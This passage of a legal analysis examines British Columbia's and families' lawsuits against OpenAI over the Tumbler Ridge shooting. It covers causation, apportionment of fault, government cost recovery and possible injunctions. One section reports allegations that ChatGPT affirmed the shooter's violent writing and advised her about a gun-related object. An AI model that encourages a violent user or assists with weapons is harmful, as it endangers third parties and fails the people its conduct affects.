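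August 2025, six months before the attack, was about two months after OpenAI closed the shooter's account. OpenAI can argue that officers who visited in June would have found no plot, only a troubled teenager and someone else's guns in a safe. The province can answer that June was the best time to step in, before she allegedly had an accomplice and advice on secrecy. Bryant also allegedly told the FBI that the shooter had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hidden them in her room. If she stole them after June, a search in June would not have found them in her room, but if a police visit had frightened her family into moving the guns, that might have prevented the theft.

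Warnings to police sometimes fail to prevent an attack. In April 2014, a mother in California became alarmed by videos her son had posted online. Sheriff's deputies visited him in Isla Vista, found him polite and left without watching the videos or checking whether he owned guns. About three weeks later he killed six people. California then created a court order for taking guns from dangerous people. In 2019, Garen Wintemute and colleagues reported on 21 cases in which people had sought such orders to prevent a mass shooting. None of the threatened shootings had happened. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the orders work, since most of those people might never have attacked anyone.

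Some invented numbers show how close the question could be. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that the RCMP would have followed up, a 70 percent chance that officers would then have found enough to act on, and a 60 percent chance that their action would have prevented an attack in February. Multiplying these gives about a 38 percent chance of prevention, which is too low for the plaintiffs to win. But suppose also that whenever officers visited and official action did not prevent the attack, there was a one-in-four chance that the visit alone had led the family to secure the guns in time. That raises the total to about 51 percent, which is just enough for the plaintiffs to win.

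Juries don't calculate like this, but OpenAI will try to make them think about every step that had to go right for a call to prevent the attack, while the plaintiffs will point to all the ways a police visit might have helped. On the public evidence, either side could win this argument. The province has probably alleged enough to get past a motion to dismiss. Summary judgment would be harder, and the delivery worker in *Saelzler* lost at that stage.

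A later call to the police might have had a better chance of preventing the attack. If OpenAI had caught the shooter's second account that winter, officers could have searched for an actual plan and hidden guns. The plaintiffs' causal argument is therefore stronger for the second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about, than for the first, which its staff read.

### Whether the shooter's decision breaks the chain

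OpenAI can also argue that the shooter's crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so independent that the law stops holding earlier wrongdoers responsible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since California courts generally don't let a defendant escape liability because of a crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Here, the risk that a violent user will attack somebody is the reason to call the police about her.

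The plaintiffs also do not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted the details. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver's car left a Los Angeles street and hit a man trapped in a phone booth by a jammed door. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find the general danger foreseeable even if that particular crash was unlikely. Similarly, if reviewers did see a credible threat in June 2025, the attack in February 2026 could be the kind of harm they had in mind.

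Bryant's alleged role gives OpenAI a somewhat stronger argument. *U.S. man charged for conspiring with Tumbler Ridge killer* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the FBI says she had the information and the ability to alert police but encouraged the murders instead. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen her in particular. But an attack can have several causes, and someone else's failure to call the police doesn't excuse an earlier failure to do so. Her alleged role will probably matter more when a jury divides the blame.

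### Whether ChatGPT's replies made a difference

The claim that ChatGPT was unsafe requires separate proof of causation, which does not depend on what the RCMP would have done. The plaintiffs have to show that without ChatGPT's replies, the shooter probably would not have attacked, or would have hurt fewer people.

The plaintiffs could argue that ChatGPT's replies strengthened the shooter's intent. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes ChatGPT telling her "You can still be twisted". Months of such approval could make a violent fantasy feel more acceptable to someone already unwell. But approving of a dark piece of writing is different from approving of an attack. The plaintiffs would need psychiatric experts to explain how one led to the other, and those experts couldn't interview her.

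OpenAI can point to several other explanations. Police had been called to the shooter's home for years over her mental health problems, and the earlier gun seizure came long before the June review. Her use of ChatGPT had reportedly dropped by the end, while Bryant was allegedly encouraging her. US authorities also say Bryant tried at times to talk her out of it. If so, she may still have been open to persuasion, which makes it more plausible that a chatbot's replies influenced her, or could have, in either direction. Bryant's attempts also suggest that she could hear objections and go ahead anyway.

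The argument about means is easier to test. The New York Times (2026) reported that the shooter took two guns from her home, so ChatGPT's reported advice about a gun-related object would matter only if she used it in the attack and it made the attack possible or deadlier. Police evidence should show whether it did. If it didn't, the plaintiffs will have to rely on the harder argument about her intent.

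### How California and British Columbia divide the blame

A jury that finds OpenAI liable can still put most of the fault on other people. In California, each defendant may have to pay all of a plaintiff's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, however small its share of the fault. Under a rule that voters approved in 1986, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and grief.

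That share can be small when someone else committed the violence. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to a man who had attacked a bar's customer, 20 percent to the bar and 5 percent to the customer. A California appeals court held that the bar owed only 20 percent of the customer's non-economic losses. The attacker was still liable for his own share, but the Tumbler Ridge shooter is dead and presumably left little money.

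OpenAI can blame others without bringing them into the lawsuit. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), a farm worker hurt by a grape harvester sued the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court held that the jury could assign part of the fault to his employer, which he couldn't sue. OpenAI could therefore ask a jury to assign part of the fault to Bryant and the RCMP, though it would have to show that they were legally at fault.

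In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that people who commit intentional wrongs can't use the 1986 rule to reduce what they owe. If the families proved their aiding-and-abetting claim, that OpenAI knowingly helped the shooter, they could argue that the company should pay for all their grief as well as their bills.

Under British Columbia's Negligence Act, by contrast, a plaintiff who did nothing wrong can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, including the part for pain and suffering. That defendant can then try to recover the other wrongdoers' shares from them. If the plaintiff was partly at fault, each defendant owes only its own share of the award.

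The table shows the most OpenAI could owe under these rules for each $100 of loss. It uses a hypothetical verdict that assigns 60 percent of the fault to the shooter, 20 percent to OpenAI and 20 percent to public bodies for which the province is legally responsible.

| Loss | California | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| A family's economic loss | $100 | $100 |
| A family's non-economic loss | $20 | $100, within Canada's cap |
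| The province's spending, if it can recover it at all | $80 | $20 |

The province therefore has its own reason to want California law. Under that law, OpenAI would have to cover the shooter's share of the province's economic loss, and the province would lose only the 20 percent attributed to its own fault. Under British Columbia's law, if the province were at all at fault, it could not collect the shooter's share from OpenAI.

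### When the plaintiff may share the blame

The families can say that they did nothing wrong, whatever the police or doctors may have done. That is harder for the province to say, because it runs or pays for many of the institutions that OpenAI listed in the motions Weichel reported.

In small towns like Tumbler Ridge, the RCMP works as the provincial police under contract. British Columbia's Police Act makes the province liable for wrongs that its provincial police commit on duty. Health authorities also carry out provincial policy, although the doctors who assessed the shooter may have been independent. If a judge ordered the guns returned after a proper hearing, OpenAI would have less success blaming the province for their return, because courts are independent of the government.

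By suing in a US court, the province has also given up its immunity there against counterclaims arising from the same events. OpenAI could try to make the province contribute to whatever it has to pay the families. Canada's federal government hasn't sued, so it keeps its immunity.

OpenAI would still have to prove that somebody in these institutions was careless, not just that people in several public services met the shooter and didn't stop her. Doctors release many distressed patients who never hurt anyone, and police often have no legal basis for keeping a lawful owner's guns. OpenAI has asked for its own reviewers to be judged with the same understanding.

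Blaming the police is also risky for OpenAI. If it persuades a jury that competent officers would have stopped the shooter with what they already knew, the jury may conclude that a warning from OpenAI would also have led them to stop her. The company has a stronger defence on causation if nothing the police could have done would have stopped her, but then it has little reason to blame them. It can argue these positions as alternatives, though probably not with equal conviction.

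The province has a similar problem, because to win on causation it needs officers to testify that a report about the shooter's chats would have led to firm action. OpenAI's lawyers will then ask them why her earlier apprehension and the gun seizure didn't lead to such action. The best answer would be that the chats were the first evidence that she wanted to kill other people. The public can't yet tell whether that is true, because police have not released the details of the earlier visits.

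### The official investigations

Much of the missing evidence is in the RCMP's files. In May, Nina Krieger, the province's public safety minister, said that the investigation was in its final stages and that the coroner had called an inquest because there would be no criminal process (The Canadian Press, 2026). But in July the local detachment still described the investigation as "active and ongoing" (Hitchins, 2026). In a letter of 23 September, RCMP Commissioner Mike Duheme wrote that he couldn't predict when it would end (Bronskill, 2026). Less than two weeks later, US authorities announced Bryant's arrest.

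The shooter's devices could show when planning for the attack began, a central question in the civil cases. MacMahon and Holliday reported that investigators asked a court in February for permission to search several phones and laptops for messages, documents and internet history. If these show that the shooter was already planning an attack by June 2025, the province can argue that there would have been evidence for officers to find. If the first signs of a plan date from the autumn, OpenAI's argument about timing becomes much stronger.

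Duheme promised that the RCMP would take part in the inquest and review any recommendations. Witnesses may have to explain in public how the guns were returned and what happened after the shooter's apprehension. None of the coverage gives a date for the hearings, and Bryant's trial could delay them.

No one has reported a full public inquiry either, which in British Columbia could make findings of misconduct. The provincial cabinet could order one, but the province would then be paying for an examination of its own institutions that OpenAI's lawyers could use in the company's defence.

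## Whether a government can recover its costs from an AI company

Even if the province proves that OpenAI carelessly failed to call the RCMP and that a call would have prevented the attack, it may recover only a small part of what it wants. US courts generally don't let a government bill a wrongdoer for police, ambulances and other public services. The families don't have this problem, because medical bills and lost earnings are ordinary personal injury losses, while the province spent money because other people were hurt.

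### The train derailment at Flagstaff

On 31 March 1981, four railway tank cars carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona. The fire department evacuated people up to a mile away in case the gas leaked or exploded. The city spent $41,954.81 on overtime, equipment, medical staff and food for the evacuees, and sued the railway to get it back. It lost in the Ninth Circuit's *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Ry. Co* (1983). (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Corley.)

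The judges thought taxpayers already shared the cost of emergencies reasonably, and companies and their insurers had planned on that basis. A legislature could pass a law if its government wanted to shift the cost. It made no difference whether the railway had been careless or how directly it had caused the expense. The city lost because of "the identity of the claimant and the nature of the cost", so stronger evidence against OpenAI wouldn't solve the province's problem.

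The Ninth Circuit was interpreting Arizona law, so Corley doesn't have to follow its decision if she applies the law of California or British Columbia. But a California appeals court reached a similar result in *County of San Luis Obispo v. Abalone Alliance* (1986), in which a county tried to make anti-nuclear protesters pay for policing their protests. Lawyers call this rule the free public services doctrine, a term used in the UNC School of Government's *Trying to Recover Public Costs Incurred in Dealing with Man-Made Disasters* (2013).

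The province might reply that a mass shooting in a small town requires far more than public services normally provide. Erie County, New York, made that argument after a 2009 plane crash, claiming costs "in excess of the normal provisions of police, fire, and emergency services", and also lost. Bernstein and Aisen (2013), two defence lawyers who wrote about the case, found that courts had consistently refused such claims.

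The clearest exception to the rule is a statute that allows recovery. The Arizona Legislature's *12-972. Liability for emergency services* makes people who carelessly handle hazardous materials pay for extraordinary emergency services. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Alaska's top court let cities claim the value of services they had diverted to the cleanup because a state statute allowed it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kodiak Island Borough v. Exxon Corp* (1999). California has a similar law for the cost of fighting fires, but none of these laws covers chatbots.

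A government can also recover the cost of ending a public nuisance, a condition that interferes with a community's health or safety. In 2022 a judge in Corley's court found that Walgreens had contributed to San Francisco's opioid crisis, partly because its pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without checking them properly. Walgreens later settled for about US$230 million. OpenAI's alleged failure to act on a warning is somewhat similar, but a nuisance is normally a continuing problem and the attack is over. None of the coverage mentions a nuisance claim by the province.

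The last exception, for a government protecting its own property, could matter most because of the school.

### Which costs are property and which are services

| Cost | Type of loss | Prospects in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Police and emergency crews | Public service | Poor without a statute |
| Hospital care for the wounded | Public service, but British Columbia has a statute | Better if Corley applies that statute |
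| Counselling and community recovery | Mostly public service | Poor, except for care the statute covers |
| Repairing damage to the old school | Property damage | Good for the school's owner |
| Building a new school | Property damage only in part | Uncertain |
| Building a health centre | New public facility | Very poor |

The largest known sum belongs in the last two rows. The federal and provincial governments are to pay C$200 million for a new school and a health centre, according to The Canadian Press. That total includes both governments' contributions, and the province can't normally recover money that Ottawa spent. If the school cost C$140 million and Ottawa paid half, for example, the province's loss on it would be at most C$70 million. Ottawa, which hasn't sued, also pays 30 percent of the cost of the RCMP's work as the provincial police.

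There is no report that the attack damaged an existing health centre. The new one may be a good way to help a grieving town, but it will serve residents for decades, and OpenAI can fairly argue that most of its value is unrelated to the shooting.

The school is a better claim, but it may belong to the school board, since boards in British Columbia usually own their schools. According to *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026), the province is working with the board of School District 59 on the litigation, and the local district has its own suit. The board can claim for damage to its building and the province for what it paid towards a replacement, but they can't both collect for the same loss.

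Even the school's owner may not recover the price of a new one. California courts usually award the cost of repairs or the building's lost value, whichever is less, and repairing the damage from the attack would cost far less than a new school. To recover that price, the plaintiffs will have to argue that the killings made the building unusable as a school. That is true for the people who would have to go back to it, but it is an unusual kind of property damage.

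California also generally doesn't let people recover purely financial losses through negligence claims. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents from a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The state's Supreme Court rejected their claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The province's claims for much of its spending on recovery could fail for the same reason.

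In October 2024, US federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let school districts pursue most of their negligence claims against social media companies over the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems. A state judge in Los Angeles had rejected similar claims that June. The federal ruling is probably the best recent support for the province and the school district, but it concerned an alleged continuing problem among students rather than the aftermath of one crime.

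Canadian law is more favourable to the province. In *Attorney General for Ontario v. Fatehi* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada let Ontario recover the cost of cleaning up its highway after a collision. British Columbia recovered about C$3.5 million from a logging company for the cost of fighting a forest fire and restoring the burned land. Both cases involved public property, so they support recovering costs related to the school more than the cost of policing.

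Since 2009, a general statute, the Health Care Costs Recovery Act, has let British Columbia recover the cost of hospital care from whoever wrongfully injured the patient. The province would still have to prove that OpenAI was at fault, but the Act should overcome the objection that governments can't claim for public services. News coverage of the lawsuit doesn't mention the Act. For the province to rely on it, Corley would have to decide that provincial law applied.

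### Canada's tobacco case and Mexico's gun case

Foreign governments can sue in US courts, but under the revenue rule, US judges won't collect their taxes. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York, ruled against Canada on that basis in *Attorney General of Canada v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Holdings, Inc.* (2001).

Canada doubled its cigarette taxes in 1991. It alleged that R.J. Reynolds companies then exported Canadian cigarettes to the United States and sold them to distributors who smuggled them back. Canada sued under RICO, a US racketeering law that provides for triple damages, and sought the lost taxes and the cost of catching smugglers.

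The court dismissed the whole case by two votes to one. An award for lost taxes would have required a US judge to decide who owed what under Canadian tax law, and the majority thought that amounted to enforcing that law. The majority also rejected the claim for policing costs because Canada had spent that money enforcing the same taxes. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* likewise described the policing costs as "associated law enforcement costs".

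Judge Guido Calabresi, dissenting in the same case, wrote that the revenue rule "has nothing to do with this case". Canada was seeking damages under an American statute, not asking a US court to collect taxes. But the Supreme Court declined to hear Canada's appeal. It later told the Second Circuit to reconsider a similar ruling against the European Community, and that court reached the same result in 2005.

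British Columbia should be able to distinguish this case easily, because the province isn't claiming lost taxes and Corley wouldn't need to interpret any tax law to decide whether OpenAI was careless. OpenAI could point out that taxes paid for the province's response, but that argument goes too far, because it would also prevent a foreign government from suing a driver who crashed into its embassy.

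Mexico's lawsuit against gun makers looks more like the province's. In 2021, Mexico sued seven American companies over the violence that Mexican cartels commit with smuggled guns. It sought compensation for public costs and changes to how the companies did business. A US statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. An exception might have applied if Mexico had adequately alleged that the companies aided illegal sales, but the US Supreme Court unanimously held in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) that it hadn't.

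No similar statute protects AI companies. The province's negligence claim also doesn't depend on aiding and abetting, and it concerns one user whose conversations OpenAI's staff had read. Mexico complained about a much longer chain of events, in which dealers supplied traffickers, who in turn supplied cartels.

The Court didn't decide whether a foreign government can recover its costs, but Mexico's status as a foreign government wasn't the reason it rejected the case.

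An American state can sometimes sue to protect its residents' welfare even if the state itself has lost nothing, but US courts have usually refused to let foreign governments do this without permission from Congress or a treaty. In 2000 a federal appeals court rejected Mexico's attempt to sue a Maine egg farm for discriminating against Mexican workers. The province therefore has to rely on harm to itself, which again raises the problem of public services.

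### What the tobacco and opioid statutes changed

British Columbia has compared this case to its suits against tobacco and opioid companies, but special statutes gave it advantages in those cases that it doesn't have against OpenAI.

British Columbia's tobacco statute lets the government sue for the total cost of treating smoking-related disease in a population. It makes this much easier than an ordinary negligence case:

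- The government doesn't have to identify individual patients or prove why each one became ill. It can use statistics.
- It must prove that a company breached a duty to the public and that smoking can cause the disease. The court then presumes that the breach led people to smoke and that smoking made a share of them ill, unless the company proves otherwise.
- The judge can divide the cost among companies by market share.

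The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the tobacco statute in 2005, even though it applied to conduct from decades earlier. The 2018 opioid statute largely follows the same model. These laws are powerful, but recovering money under them is slow. British Columbia first sued tobacco companies in 1998, and it was paid only after a court approved a settlement in 2025.

In March 2024 Niki Sharma introduced a broader bill that would have let the province recover costs from companies whose products or services harmed people's health, including social media companies. Its wording probably covered chatbots. Business groups objected, and the government paused the bill the following month after large social media companies agreed to work with the province on online safety.

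A new cost-recovery law on the tobacco model could be useful if chatbots were worsening mental illness among thousands of people, but it would help much less with Tumbler Ridge. The victims are known, so the province doesn't need statistics to identify them. It would have difficulty showing that a phone call would have prevented the attack. The legislature could write a presumption about that too, but the law would then look designed to win a particular case. It would also cover only health care costs, so the province couldn't use it to recover the cost of a school.

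Corley might refuse to apply such a law on public policy grounds. If the law was meant to punish, OpenAI could also cite the revenue rule's treatment of foreign penalties. The province would have a better chance of using the law in its own courts, where OpenAI says the private suits belong.

### The reporting law Kyla Lee wants

In July Kyla Lee, a Vancouver lawyer, argued that the province had neglected a faster option. It could require companies by law to report credible threats to the police, instead of spending years litigating an untested duty of care. Ujjal Dosanjh, a former attorney general of British Columbia, had called for such a law. Lee thinks the legislature could pass one in a single session.

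This is a good criticism if the aim is to prevent another attack. The province already requires hospitals to tell police when they treat a gunshot wound, so a reporting duty for AI companies would have a precedent. A statute could also define the threats that companies must report, which would be fairer than leaving them to learn the standard from a jury.

But Lee goes too far in describing a reporting law as something the province "controls completely". Ottawa has authority over criminal law, and OpenAI could argue that a provincial duty to report threats intrudes on that authority. The company could also object to a province regulating decisions made in San Francisco. The province would answer that it is regulating a service its residents use, which is a reasonable argument that might still fail.

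A reporting law also wouldn't pay for anything that has already happened. The province can pass one and keep suing, and Lee calls these "two different projects".

No direct reply from the government has been reported. The closest is Sharma's call for "strong national safeguards" when the province sued, which Omid reported along with Sharma's request for changes to the Criminal Code. National rules would avoid having different rules in each province, but this doesn't explain why British Columbia couldn't act while it waited for Ottawa.

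### Why Florida has an easier claim

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its lawsuit against the company and Altman alleges that they failed to warn users about ChatGPT's dangers and marketed it as safe, including for children, Bond reported. Florida is also criminally investigating the company over the Florida State University shooting. It expanded that investigation after prosecutors alleged that a suspect in the killing of two University of South Florida students had used ChatGPT beforehand, according to TechSpot.

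States usually bring claims about misleading marketing under consumer protection statutes. Florida's statute allows penalties of up to US$10,000 for each wilful violation, as well as court orders to stop the conduct. To win penalties, Florida would have to show that OpenAI's statements or practices were deceptive or unfair, but not that ChatGPT caused a shooting or that the state had spent any money. The First Amendment would also be less of an obstacle, because it doesn't protect false advertising.

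British Columbia can't use these powers. It could enforce its own consumer law at home, but a US court probably wouldn't collect the penalties. Both governments complain that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe. Florida can base its case on that complaint, but in British Columbia's case it mostly supports a claim about a phone call.

Florida would lose much of this advantage if it asked OpenAI to repay public spending. Miami-Dade County sued gun makers over the cost of responding to shootings and asked a judge to order safer designs, but a Florida appeals court rejected the case in 2001. The court thought the county was trying to regulate guns through the courts after failing to get the legislature to do it.

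### What a judge could make OpenAI change

To get an injunction, the province must show a real threat of future harm to itself, and *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) shows how strictly courts can apply this requirement. Police had put a man in a chokehold during a traffic stop, and he asked a court to restrict the practice. The US Supreme Court held that he could sue for damages but not for an injunction, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. OpenAI can argue that another attack in British Columbia, following another missed referral, is just as speculative.

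An injunction would probably also be narrow. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't order more than is needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. That suggests an order would cover only ChatGPT users in British Columbia, or threats against people there.

A judge could most easily order changes to what OpenAI does after its staff identify a danger. The order could require OpenAI to apply written referral criteria, keep a record of refused recommendations and let an independent monitor check them. Better checks for banned users would be harder to order, because the judge would have to decide how much checking is enough. Changes to what ChatGPT writes would be harder still, because OpenAI would invoke the First Amendment and judges are especially reluctant to restrict speech in advance.

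An order to scan every conversation could make it harder to prosecute dangerous Americans. The US Constitution limits searches by the government, but not searches a company makes on its own initiative. If a court forced OpenAI to search users' messages for the police, defendants could argue that the company was acting for the government and ask judges to exclude what it found. An order to report what OpenAI's staff had already found would carry less of that risk.

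A settlement could go further than any of these orders, because companies can agree to changes that a judge couldn't impose. When American states settled with three large opioid distributors in 2021, the companies agreed to pay up to US$21 billion and to set up a shared system for tracking suspicious orders. An agreement with OpenAI could require the company to undergo outside audits and publish its referral figures. Florida may have more leverage to get such an agreement because it can threaten penalties and a prosecution, while British Columbia's main threat is a damages claim that could shrink to the cost of repairing a school.
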